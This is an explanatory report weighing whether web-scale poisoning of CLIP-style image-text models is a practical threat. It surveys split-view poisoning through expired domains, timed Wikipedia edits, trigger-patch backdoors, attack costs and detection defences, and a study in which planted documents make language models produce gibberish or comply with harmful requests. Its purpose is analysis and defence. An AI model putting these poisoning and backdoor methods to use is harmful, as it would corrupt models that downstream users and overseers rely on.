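# How serious a real-world threat is the web-scale poisoning of multimodal foundation models

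## What is being poisoned, and what would count as a real attack

Data poisoning means deliberately placing examples in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. The targets here are multimodal foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models that handle images as well as text and that other people reuse for tasks such as image search, image generation or content filtering. The best-known ones learn from hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs that software gathers from the open web, and no human reviews those pairs one by one. A stranger who controls a few web addresses may therefore be able to change how the model behaves, and experiments show that this can work. Yet Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, knew of no case in which anyone had poisoned a web-scale dataset outside a study, and people disagree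 about how reassuring that is.

### How a CLIP-style model learns

Much of the research on this threat attacks CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, or open copies of it. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes CLIP as two neural networks trained together. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that the vectors for an image and its own caption point in nearly the same direction.

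A batch might contain three pairs: a dog captioned "my dog in the snow", a ball game captioned "point guard goes for a dunk", and a teapot captioned "blue china teapot". Three images and three captions make nine possible pairings, of which only three are real. The training software scores the similarity of all nine, then adjusts both encoders slightly so that the real pairings score higher and the false ones score lower, before moving on to the next batch. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, with more than a billion possible pairings each, and went through their 400 million pairs 32 times.

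The model learns what a picture shows only from its caption, with no labelling by hand, which makes the method cheap but open to attack. To sort photos into cats and dogs, a user encodes the phrases "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks whichever lies closer to the photo. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it takes no further training examples. Used this way, CLIP matched the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 had learned from. Other users keep only the image encoder and train a small classifier on its vectors. Both uses depend on where the encoder places an image, and a false caption influences that position during training just as a true one does.

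### Where the pairs come from

OpenAI released CLIP but not its training data, so a non-profit, LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network), built open substitutes, first LAION-400M and then LAION-5B. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they built the second. They started from Common Crawl, an archive that publishes a snapshot of some 3 billion web pages about once a month, and extracted every image that had alt-text, the short description that web authors attach for screen readers and for when a picture fails to load. They downloaded the images, discarded tiny files and very short texts, and used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to check that each picture matched its text. They removed English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and pairs in other languages below 0.26. From roughly 50 billion images, this left 5.85 billion image-text pairs.

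So the captions come from whoever built the page. In LAION-5B, the research project Knowing Machines counted nearly 155 million pairs from Pinterest, 140 million from the shop platform Shopify and 72 million from SlidePlayer, a site for sharing slides. Together these make up only about 6% of the dataset. The rest is spread across a very large number of sites. Carlini and colleagues counted 5.6 million domains in the smaller LAION-400M alone.

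LAION's datasets contain no images. Each entry holds an image's web address, caption, dimensions, similarity score and a couple of automatic flags. LAION's *Questions, answered* calls the datasets "simply indexes to the internet" and explains that the organisation discarded the photos after scoring them. Five billion images fill several hundred terabytes, which the LAION-5B datasheet gives as a reason not to archive them. Copyright is another reason, because LAION does not own the images and relies on a research exception in European and German law for the right to analyse them. Carlini and colleagues also cite privacy. Anyone who wants to train on such a URL-index dataset must fetch the images themselves, usually with img2dataset, a free tool that can download all of LAION-5B in a week on ten machines.

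The list stays fixed, but the content at each address can change. Two teams that download the same list a year apart may get different pictures. If a domain has lapsed in between, its new owner, who may have paid very little for it, decides what the second team gets from it. Carlini and colleagues named this split-view poisoning. The caption remains as LAION recorded it, so the attacker controls only the picture. They also described frontrunning poisoning, a variant for datasets that do publish saved content, such as the regular dumps of Wikipedia. The attacker edits a page shortly before the scheduled snapshot, and the edit stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer undoes it on the live page within minutes.

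### Targeted poisoning and backdoors

Split-view and frontrunning attacks are ways to get poisoned data into a training set. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) was the first paper to study the separate question of what that data does to models of this type.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to misread one chosen input, such as a particular photo of a dog that it should identify as a basketball. The attacker collects captions that mention basketballs, such as "A photo of a kid playing with a basketball", and adds the same dog photo to the training data with each caption. Training can fit a false pair by moving the picture's vector towards the caption's or the caption's vector towards the picture's, but only the first helps the attacker. With many different basketball captions, moving one picture's vector is easier than moving the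 vectors of all the captions, so training moves the picture's.

A backdoor works on any input that carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Carlini and Terzis pasted a 16-by-16-pixel checkerboard patch into the corner of many different photos and gave them all captions about the same target label. The photos had little else in common, so the model learned to associate the patch with the label. Adding the patch to nearly any picture could then make the model assign it that label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that a backdoor requires the attacker to control inputs when the model is used, as well as training data.

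The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted. For targeted poisoning, Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images, and counted how many misread the chosen picture. Planting three image-caption pairs, a poisoning rate of 0.0001%, succeeded 40% of the time. The backdoor needed about 300 images, or 0.01%, to succeed half the time. None of the poisoned models had a statistically significant drop in accuracy on ordinary images, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the poisoning.

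The poisoning rate and the attack success rate are both limited as measures of the threat. Fortune (2025) reported on a study of language models in which a small, roughly fixed number of planted documents was enough regardless of model size, which would make the number of documents more important than the rate. The planted behaviour was harmless, since it only made the model produce gibberish. It isn't clear that this finding carries over to image-text models. In the 2021 experiments, 15 planted images among 15 million worked only 20% of the time, worse than three among 3 million, though the two datasets differ in more than size. The attack success rate is measured only after the bad data is in the training set, so it leaves out how hard it is to get the data there.

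### What has to hold for anyone to come to harm

That starting point is the norm in the field. A recent survey, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, defines data poisoning as the injection of malicious samples "assuming attacker access to the training set". Carlini and colleagues had complained three years earlier about an enormous literature that begins from the same presumption. For a threat in the world, access is only part of the story. All of the following have to hold:

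1. Someone tries. This takes a motive as well as a method.
2. The data is collected. Either the dataset's builders pick it up, or later downloaders do.
3. It survives filtering. Carlini and Terzis argue that filters for duplicate images are easy to evade with a little noise or a few changed words. A similarity filter like LAION's looks more awkward for the attacker, since a dog captioned as a basketball is just the sort of mismatch it removes. But LAION ran that filter on the original pictures. A picture swapped in afterwards escapes it unless the people training the model score everything again.
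4. The model learns it. This is what the attack success rate measures.
5. Somebody releases the model and people use it. The LAION-5B datasheet advises against putting models trained on the raw dataset into production, yet the image generator Stable Diffusion trained on subsets of it. Reuse of saved weights can stretch this step a long way, because one poisoned checkpoint may end up inside many products.
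6. The changed behaviour matters to somebody. One dog photo that a model takes for a basketball probably harms nobody. A safety filter that flags a chosen, innocent picture as pornographic might.

If each of these steps had a 50% chance of succeeding, they would all succeed one time in 64. That figure is only an illustration. The real odds could be lower, since some steps may be far less likely to succeed. They could also be higher, because the steps aren't independent, since an attacker who understands the filters will choose data that passes them. There can also be many attackers, and only one has to succeed.

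### What counts as a confirmed attack

A confirmed attack requires evidence that someone planted data on purpose, that the data entered training, and that it changed a released model in the way the person intended. This standard is demanding, since an attack could do all of this without anyone being able to prove it, especially with a backdoor that stays inactive until its trigger appears. Without some such standard, though, very different events get grouped together.

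The 2023 work on poisoning LAION and Wikipedia was a demonstration of what an attacker could have done. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, nevertheless lists it among prominent real-world cases and describes poisoning as "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability." Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains, but their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, so no outside user received a poisoned image. To measure the effect of an attack, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a test model on it.

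Hershkovitz also lists the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation that places manipulated content in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia, where language models may later pick it up. The planting looks deliberate, but this account does not establish that any model was affected, so it describes only an attempted attack, and one that involves text. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users manipulated in 2016, is closer to a real success, but they did it by talking to the live system, without having to plant anything on the web for it to scrape.

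*Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post by the security writer Schneier, describes a tech journalist who spent 20 minutes on a web page that falsely called him the best hot-dog eater in his profession. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. A day is very little time for a company to retrain and release a model, so the chatbots most likely found the page through live search. That is a real weakness, but it doesn't involve the training data, despite the post's title.

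The remaining category is accidents. While looking for signs of real attacks, Carlini and colleagues found one domain in Conceptual Captions whose new owner, a domain squatter, returned an advertisement for every image. Anyone who downloaded the dataset after that got adverts paired with the old captions, which is split-view poisoning in every respect except intent. In a far more serious case, LAION (2024) removed 2,236 links from LAION-5B that matched lists of suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION considers many of those links dead, so the figure is an upper bound, but all of them had passed its filters. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone put them there to alter a model. These accidents show that unwanted material can get through collection and filtering (steps 2 and 3), but they are not evidence that anyone is attempting an attack.

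This evidence has led to three views of the threat. In the first, the danger is present and practical, because an attacker with little money or skill can already put chosen images into datasets that people still download. In the second, poisoning is mostly a laboratory finding, because the experiments use conditions favorable to the attacker that may not exist in real training pipelines, and no attack has been confirmed. In the third, the danger lies in the reuse of open image-text encoders, because one poisoned checkpoint could pass its flaw to every downstream model built on it.

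## The case that the threat is practical now

Researchers who see web-scale poisoning as a present danger cite two measurements. Very few planted examples can change a CLIP-style model's behavior, and in 2023 an attacker could have paid about $60 a year for enough space in a public dataset to plant far more than that. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three of the main papers behind this case, so the evidence comes from a fairly small group of researchers, though others have also poisoned CLIP-style models.

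### How few planted pairs it takes

Older backdoor attacks on image classifiers typically needed control of about 1% of the training data. A comparable attack on OpenAI's CLIP would have required altering a million images or more, which Carlini and Terzis considered unrealistic. Their own attacks needed only three planted image-caption pairs to cause a targeted error and about 300 images to install a backdoor.

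For each targeted attack, they drew a random photo from a held-out part of Conceptual Captions and a random label from the 1,000 in ImageNet. They planted between 1 and 512 pairs linking the two and trained the model from scratch. An attack succeeded only if the trained model gave the photo that exact label, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries. With three planted pairs, the success rate was 40% (roughly 13 of 32 models), far above chance. With so few models, that rate is approximate, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 25% to 57%.

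Carlini and Terzis used only 32 models to test all their targeted attacks, because one model can carry several unrelated ones. Backdoors needed more compute to study because each model could hold only one, so they trained 32 new models at each of three poisoning rates (0.0005%, 0.01% and 0.05%), which took about 10,000 GPU-hours.

The trigger also changes how the model represents images. Two unrelated photos normally have a similarity of about 0.1, but this rises to 0.78 when both carry the checkerboard patch. The encoder has learned to place patched photos close together, near the captions that the attacker chose, so a zero-shot classifier gives them the attacker's label. Even a patch of 4 by 4 pixels on a 224 by 224 image had an effect.

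Bigger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in only some runs, and one with 30 million learned it every time. Progress in model-building may therefore not solve the problem by itself.

The backdoor sometimes failed when users trained their own classifier on the encoder's vectors, even where it worked on the zero-shot version of the same model. Carlini and Terzis had no explanation for this. By contrast, targeted attacks that fooled one kind of classifier also fooled the other.

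In 2021 the pair wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody used these models where security mattered. That soon changed when Stable Diffusion was released with a safety filter that judges pictures by their CLIP vectors. This filter was one of the targets in the next study.

### Buying a place in the dataset

The 2021 experiments began with the bad data already in the training set. In a study posted in 2023 and revised for a 2024 security conference, Carlini and colleagues asked how an attacker could put it there. They assumed someone with little skill, little money and no inside contacts, who has only the published list of web addresses and cannot add entries to the dataset or alter its captions.

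Split-view poisoning is practical because anyone can register a domain name once its owner stops paying the renewal fee. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything or know when the next download will happen. Criminals have already bought the lapsed domains of defunct banks and abandoned code libraries to steal data or spread malware.

To measure how much of each dataset an attacker could control by buying expired domains, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it, and as buyable only if a registrar also listed it for sale. They excluded names held by domain squatters, who tend to ask high prices and negotiate slowly. They then ranked the remaining domains by images per dollar and calculated what share of each dataset $1,000 would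 buy. The table below gives these shares, and its last column multiplies each share by the size of the dataset.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Share for sale for $1,000 | Roughly how many images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 232,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | at least 0.02% | 453,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | at least 0.02% | 254,000 |
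| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 14,000 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 600 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | 200 |

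Domains expire over time, so the oldest datasets have the largest share of images on expired domains. But web-scale datasets are so much larger that even a small share amounts to hundreds of thousands of images. New datasets are affected too. On the day the image-text dataset COYO-700M was released, 30 August 2022, Carlini and colleagues found that about 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains, which cost less than $1,000 in total. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, and some of the earliest sites had lapsed in the meantime.

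The $60 figure comes from the same ranking, with prices from Google Domains in July 2023. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,800 images, at a seventh of a cent each. Carlini and colleagues extend the claim to all ten datasets, but this fits poorly with their own table, which lists the share of LAION-2B-en that $1,000 buys only as 0.01% or more. The claim is safer for LAION-400M and COYO-700M, the two datasets they name in their abstract.

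### Counting the downloads that an attacker could have reached

A swapped image reaches only people who download it after the swap. Most of these datasets were at least a year old by 2022, and their users might all have been working from copies they had already saved. To check whether people were still downloading the images, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset, three that had hosted the most images and three chosen at random, and logged all requests to those domains for twelve months from August 2022.

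The researchers' domains received about 15 million requests a month, or roughly six a second, and much of this was ordinary web traffic or search crawlers. They therefore set strict conditions for counting visits as a dataset download. A single internet address had to request at least 90% of the dataset's images listed on their six domains, including some from each, and at least half of its requests to those domains had to be for images in that dataset. For Conceptual Captions, these conditions cut the number of addresses from 2,401 a month to 64. The remaining visitors also requested images in the same random order as the published list, another sign that they were downloading the dataset. The default signature of img2dataset, the free download tool, appeared on 77% of the traffic.

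Over six months, researchers counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned. Conceptual Captions accounted for at least 29 a month, LAION-400M for at least 10 and LAION-2B-en for at least 7.

The true number of downloads could well be higher. Anyone who spread a download over several IP addresses would probably have failed the 90% test, as would anyone who fetched only part of a list, which was common for the largest datasets. For instance, LAION-Aesthetics consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en, so somebody who downloads it visits only some of the URLs in the parent list. On the other hand, nobody knows how many of the 800 downloads led to a trained model, or how many of those models were released. Some of the downloaders were probably students trying out a tool.

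### The test on LAION-400M

Carlini and Terzis wrote false captions, but an attacker who buys domains can't. LAION-400M is also more than a hundred times larger than their dataset. Carlini and colleagues trained their test model to see whether the attack would still work despite these two differences.

An attacker cannot change the captions LAION has recorded, but this is a smaller obstacle than it seems because the attacker can choose domains whose captions already mention the right thing. For example, an attacker might want the model to mistake one particular photo of a lighthouse for an apple. To carry out this kind of attack, the researchers selected 1,000 entries whose captions contained the word "apple" and whose images were on domains for sale. They replaced all 1,000 images with the same unrelated photo and left the captions unchanged. The model then trained on that photo with a thousand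 different captions about apples. The same variety of captions made the 2021 attack work.

They did this for ten ImageNet labels. They also tried to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter block another ten harmless photos. The filter compares an image's vector with the vectors of a list of forbidden concepts and blocks the image if any similarity is too high. LAION-400M has an automatic tag for entries that are probably unsafe, so for each harmless photo, the researchers replaced 1,000 of the tagged images with copies of it. For each group of ten, the domains cost no more than $1,000 in total.

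Training a model of this size is expensive, so all twenty attacks went into a single run. It produced one model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder, a common mid-sized design, which went through the data 32 times on 16 GPUs. The object-label attack succeeded for 60% of the targets and the safety-filter attack for over 90%. (The appendix gives a flat 90% for the filter attack. It also gives the poisoning rate as 0.000025%, but 1,000 images in 408 million is 0.00025%, as the main text has it.)

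With ten targets in each group, 60% means six photos. The 95% interval runs from about 31% to 83% for six out of ten, and from about 60% to 98% for nine out of ten. All of the results come from one trained model, so they don't show how much success varies between training runs. Still, chance would almost never give six photos out of ten a specific wrong label from a list of 1,000.

For common subjects, an ordinary person could easily afford these attacks. The $60 budget would have bought 40,800 images, about 40 times the 1,000 that each attack used. All twenty attacks together used 20,000 images, which is about half of what $60 buys and 0.005% of the dataset. However, someone who spends $60 on the cheapest images gets whatever captions come with them, while each attack needed captions about one subject. The researchers therefore allowed themselves $1,000 for each group of ten attacks, or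 up to $100 per target on average. They also chose the ten object labels because at least 1,000 captions on cheap domains mentioned them. An attacker who targets a little-known person or product may not find that many at any price.

Each attack in the run targeted one chosen photo, and none planted a backdoor. The claim that someone could plant a working trigger in a model trained on hundreds of millions of pairs therefore rests on the 2021 experiments, which used 3 million.

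### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Frontrunning depends more on timing than on money. Wikipedia takes a full snapshot of its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying the articles in a fixed order over about a day. Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict when a given article would be copied to within about half an hour in most cases. Roughly a third of the reversals they examined came more than an hour after the edit. From these two findings, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot. They called this estimate conservative, but they never edited anything to test it, and they conceded that limits on editing speed and bans on offending accounts would keep a real attacker well below it. Of the 35 other language editions they studied, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. This route matters less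 than expired domains for image-text models, since Wikipedia is mainly used to train language models, although some URL-index datasets list images from its articles.

### Whether sheer size protects a model

Poisoning should get harder each year as datasets grow if an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data. That was the usual assumption about text models until Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text proportional to its size (about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

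Each poisoned document began with ordinary prose, followed by a short keyword and then several hundred random tokens. A model that had learned the pattern wrote normally until the keyword appeared in a prompt, and then produced gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is, which is low for fluent prose and high for nonsense. A rise of 50 points after the keyword already meant the text was visibly broken.

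A hundred documents were not enough for any of the models. With 250, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200 points. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack worked about as well even when the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models see more clean text, which ought to dilute the poison, but also learn from fewer examples, and that the two effects roughly cancel.

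They found the same pattern with a second behaviour, in which a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The pattern also held when they poisoned the later stage of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. There the trigger made the model comply with those requests, and adding a hundred times more clean data barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. However, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean text. They did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage would survive the safety training that companies apply before release.

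Anthropic, whose staff took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as planting flaws in computer code, which earlier work had found harder to achieve than gibberish. Vasilios Mavroudis, one of the study's authors, sounded more worried when he spoke to Nolan (2025) for *A small amount of bad data can ‘poison’ even the largest AI*. He could imagine a model that becomes slightly less helpful to people whose questions suggest a certain language or culture. He said this would be harder to catch than a model that stops answering, which is easy to notice.

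The closest evidence on whether the near-constant number carries over to image-text models is a side experiment from 2021, in which Carlini and Terzis kept the number of planted images fixed and varied the size of the dataset from 50,000 pairs to 3 million. With 300 planted images, the backdoor was about equally strong at every size. With 75, it weakened once the dataset grew past about a million pairs. So the number of planted images seems to matter more than their share of the dataset, as long as the number is high enough. But even the largest dataset tested was less than a hundredth the size of LAION-400M.

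Newer results on small datasets also suggest that poisoning is practical. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP-style models on a million image-caption pairs and planted 35 false captions for each of 24 photos. Their attack fooled the model on 23 of the photos, while an earlier method fooled it on 15. Planting more than 35 captions per photo didn't help. Under three published defences, the success rate was still between 64% and 75%. The attack requires control of the captions, which an attacker doesn't get by buying an expired domain. Attackers would have to publish their own pages and hope that a future dataset includes them.

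Other evidence points the other way, including the weaker 2021 result on 15 million images. The text models also grew along with their data, whereas a team may well train the same CLIP design on datasets of very different sizes, with no added capacity to offset the extra clean data. Souly and colleagues saw little effect when they varied the amount of text for a model of fixed size, but they varied it only by a factor of four. The LAION-400M run used only 1,000 images per target, so it can't show whether 100 would have worked as well. The near-constant number probably carries over in part to image-text training at web scale, but none of these studies measured it there.

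The case that the threat is practical holds even if a backdoor depends on the share of the data poisoned, not the number of poisoned images. At 0.01% of the data, the rate that worked half the time in 2021, an attacker would need 40,800 images in LAION-400M, which cost $60 a year. LAION-2B-en is more than five times larger, so the attacker would need about 232,000 images, which $1,000 would have bought. If the number of images is what matters, the attack would cost less.

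Anthropic makes a related point about the text study that supports the work on expired domains. It argues that attackers are limited less by the number of documents they need than by the difficulty of getting any particular document into training, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could simply make that page longer. That difficulty is real when a company scrapes the open web and chooses what to keep. Anthropic also considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because they can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a plan. But a URL-index dataset removes much of the difficulty of getting poisoned data into training, because its list is public. Someone who buys a listed domain knows that anyone who later downloads the whole list will request images from that domain.

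The reviewers who accepted Carlini and colleagues' paper for the 2024 conference objected that the attack exposes no deep security flaw, because it works only where standard protections are missing. One such protection is a content hash, which lets a downloader notice that a file has changed. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these protections, and that three more had appeared without them after the first version of the paper was public. They compared the problem to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. SQL injection remains a worry because programmers don't always use the complete defence that exists against it.

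## The case that it is mostly a laboratory threat

Sceptics accept that poisoning works in the published experiments, but doubt that a real attacker would get the same results or choose poisoning over easier methods. Much of the criticism comes from researchers who study attacks on machine learning. Most of it concerns ordinary image classifiers, so parts of it do not apply well to CLIP-style models.

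### Complaints about how researchers imagine the attacker

Practitioners had named poisoning as the attack on machine learning that worried them most, but researchers had not tested the published methods in consistent or realistic settings. When *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) did so, the attacks' success depended heavily on the details of the setup. The paper warned that existing methods may not carry over to realistic conditions.

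*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, makes two specific criticisms. Some attacks need control of almost the whole training set, so their success is hardly surprising. Others assume that the attacker knows the exact image the model will later see, and researchers both tune and test the attack on that image. In the physical world, light and camera angle change from one photo to the next, so an attack that works on one picture of an object may fail on another.

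The complaint that poisoning requires too much data is fair for older work. The attacks in 13 of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier survey altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and those in the other three altered more. The complaint doesn't apply to CLIP-style models, where Carlini and Terzis planted a backdoor by poisoning 0.01% of the data and caused targeted errors with far less.

The complaint about exact knowledge does apply. Carlini and Terzis planted a particular photo and then checked how the model read that same photo, and the later test on LAION-400M worked the same way. The published success rates therefore don't show how the model would treat another photo of the same subject. How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. To make a safety filter block a campaign poster, an attacker only needs the filter to misread one file, which people copy and repost with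 little change. These experiments did not test whether an attacker could make a model misread a certain person in any photo.

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders could access in their systems. Of the respondents, 71.6% said that third parties had no access to their training data. Only 4.7% described a system in which an outsider could reach both the training data and the finished model's inputs, as a backdoor requires. Another type of attack, in which an outsider sends altered inputs without seeing the model's internals, was possible in the systems that 34.6% described. The team suggests that the small number of exposed systems may help explain why researchers have found so few security incidents involving AI.

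The best objection to that survey's headline figures comes from the survey itself. The question about access concerned the finished training set, but an outsider can still tamper with data at its public source. Among respondents with closed training data, 47.1% used nothing from public sources, but about 17% got more than half of their data there. And 48.1% of all respondents fine-tuned third-party models, meaning that they trained them further on their own data. Grosse and colleagues point out that an attacker can poison such a model without tampering with the final user's data. The respondents also worked mostly with modest datasets, and datasets on the scale of ImageNet were uncommon. Their answers therefore reveal little about the teams that matter most here, the much smaller group that trains image-text encoders on web data.

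### What practitioners meet and what institutions warn about

*Machine Learning Security in Industry*, an earlier survey by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), is one of the few sources of evidence about attacks on working systems. It asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. About 17% said yes, but most of their answers described data breaches or ordinary hacking, or were too vague to classify. Only five described an attack on machine learning.

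Three of the five involved evasion, which means manipulating the inputs of a finished model. One concerned job seekers who spammed a recruitment system, and two concerned image errors in self-driving cars, which the respondents doubted were deliberate. The other two involved poisoning. One respondent wrote vaguely of systems "being retrained to provide false outputs". The other described workers at a partner company who stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data because they feared automation would replace them. That is a real poisoning attack with a believable motive, but insiders carried it out by hand, so it has little in common with a stranger buying expired domains.

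Respondents who dismissed poisoning gave sensible reasons. The most common, in 14 replies, was that nobody outside the organisation could access the data. Eight doubted that an attacker would bother. Others relied on human checks of the data or on another defence. However, more respondents explained why poisoning was relevant to them than why it wasn't. Practitioners worried about poisoning far more often than they had encountered it, which could mean that the threat is exaggerated or that poisoning is hard to detect.

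Official assessments from 2025 and 2026 give sceptics limited support. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, notes that the 2025 International AI Safety Report used the finding about 250 poisoned documents to challenge the idea that larger datasets dilute poison. The survey also calls web-scale poisoning practical, citing the $60 estimate for LAION-400M. A sceptic could answer that both judgments rest on experiments already in the literature and so add no new evidence. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), an overview by Japan's AI safety institute (AISI Japan), also draws in part on academic papers, so an attack can be "known" even if no criminal has used it.

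ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*, a summary of the EU cybersecurity agency's threat report for 2025, deals more with what attackers are doing. By early 2025, AI reportedly supported more than 80% of the social engineering observed worldwide. In these attacks, criminals use AI to write better phishing messages, which does not require corrupting a model. ENISA adds that attacks on the AI supply chain are rising, but these could include malicious software hidden in shared tools as well as poisoned data.

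### From three million pairs to billions

The clearest gap between laboratory experiments and real-world training is scale. The 2021 experiments mostly used 3 million image-caption pairs, and much of the later work follows their setup. LAION-2B-en, which people use to train serious encoders, is about 770 times larger.

The small models are also inaccurate. A CLIP-style model trained on about 3 million pairs typically labels only 15 to 17% of ImageNet photos correctly in zero-shot use. OpenAI's best CLIP model from 2021 reaches about 76%, and the strongest open encoders since then have passed 80%.

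A weak model might be easier to poison because it has learned looser associations between images and words. During training, the captions of ordinary dog photos teach a model to associate all dog-like pictures with the word "dog". If the model has seen relatively few dogs, a handful of false captions can make it associate one dog photo with something else. A model that has seen millions of dogs may be more resistant.

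This explanation is a guess, and the evidence on it is mixed. Planting fifteen images among 15 million worked less often than planting three among 3 million, which fits the idea that larger datasets protect models. But larger networks learned the backdoor more readily than smaller ones, which suggests that stronger models may be more vulnerable.

The LAION-400M test is the best evidence against the argument from scale. It poisoned only one model, whose ViT-B/32 image encoder is small by current standards, but OpenAI's version of that design scores about 63% on ImageNet, roughly four times what the 3-million-pair models reach. The attack succeeded on six of ten object photos. However, it used 1,000 planted images per target where the earlier attack used three, so it doesn't show that a handful would be enough at that size. Targeted poisoning has therefore worked once at a scale that closes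 most of the accuracy gap between toy models and good ones, but none of these studies has shown a backdoor working at that scale.

Experiments may also overstate the threat by leaving out defences. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, used the same setup as Carlini and Terzis and found the planted images surprisingly easy to detect. The vectors of backdoor images have fewer close neighbours than those of most images. One simple method that worked measures an image's distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, for a fixed *k*. A refined version, which can be more accurate, divides that distance by the same distance for each of the image's *k* nearest neighbours and averages the results. An average well above 1 means the image is more isolated than its neighbours.

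The check took 15 minutes on four high-end GPUs for a dataset of about 3 million pairs. If the time grew in proportion to the data, checking LAION-2B-en would take about a week on the same hardware, which is manageable for anyone who can train on that dataset. But the check uses vectors from a model trained on the suspect data, so someone has to train a model before cleaning the dataset.

*SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, gives a reason to be careful with such results. It found that the vast majority of defences had been tested only against outdated attacks, in which the attacker controls the training labels, and warned that they may fail under realistic conditions. An attacker who buys expired domains changes the images but not the captions. The sceptics' complaint about unrealistic experiments therefore applies to defences as well as attacks.

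Huang and colleagues also found that Conceptual Captions, the unpoisoned dataset they started from, already contained an accidental backdoor, a visual pattern that acted as a trigger. A popular model from OpenCLIP, a project that trains and releases open versions of CLIP, had learned it. This wasn't an attack, but it complicates the sceptical view because it is evidence that released models can pick up triggers from web data.

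### The wait for a training run

Even if the attack would work on a real model, the attacker has to wait for somebody to download the poisoned list, train on it and release the result, and can't speed this up. The largest laboratories may never download the list, since they use a good deal of licensed and privately collected data.

Carlini and colleagues found that at least ten people or teams a month were downloading LAION-400M in 2022 and 2023. At ten downloads a month, if one in a hundred led to a released model, an attacker would wait about ten months on average for the first one, plus training time. If it were one in a thousand, the average wait would be more than eight years. Both shares are assumptions, because nobody knows the true one.

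Many attackers' goals would no longer matter by then. Misrepresenting a picture of an election candidate is useful before the vote but much less so three years later. The attacker also has to settle on a plan before training starts, and gets one attempt per training run. Someone who sends altered images to a finished model can see that one has failed and try again. In the 2023 survey, 39.5% of respondents said that outsiders could send inputs to their model.

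Testing a poisoning attack properly costs far more than carrying it out. The domains may cost $60 a year, but testing the plan on a full-sized model means training on 400 million pairs for many passes on a rack of GPUs, as the researchers did. The low-budget attackers who make the threat so worrying can't afford this, and those with enough money usually have other options.

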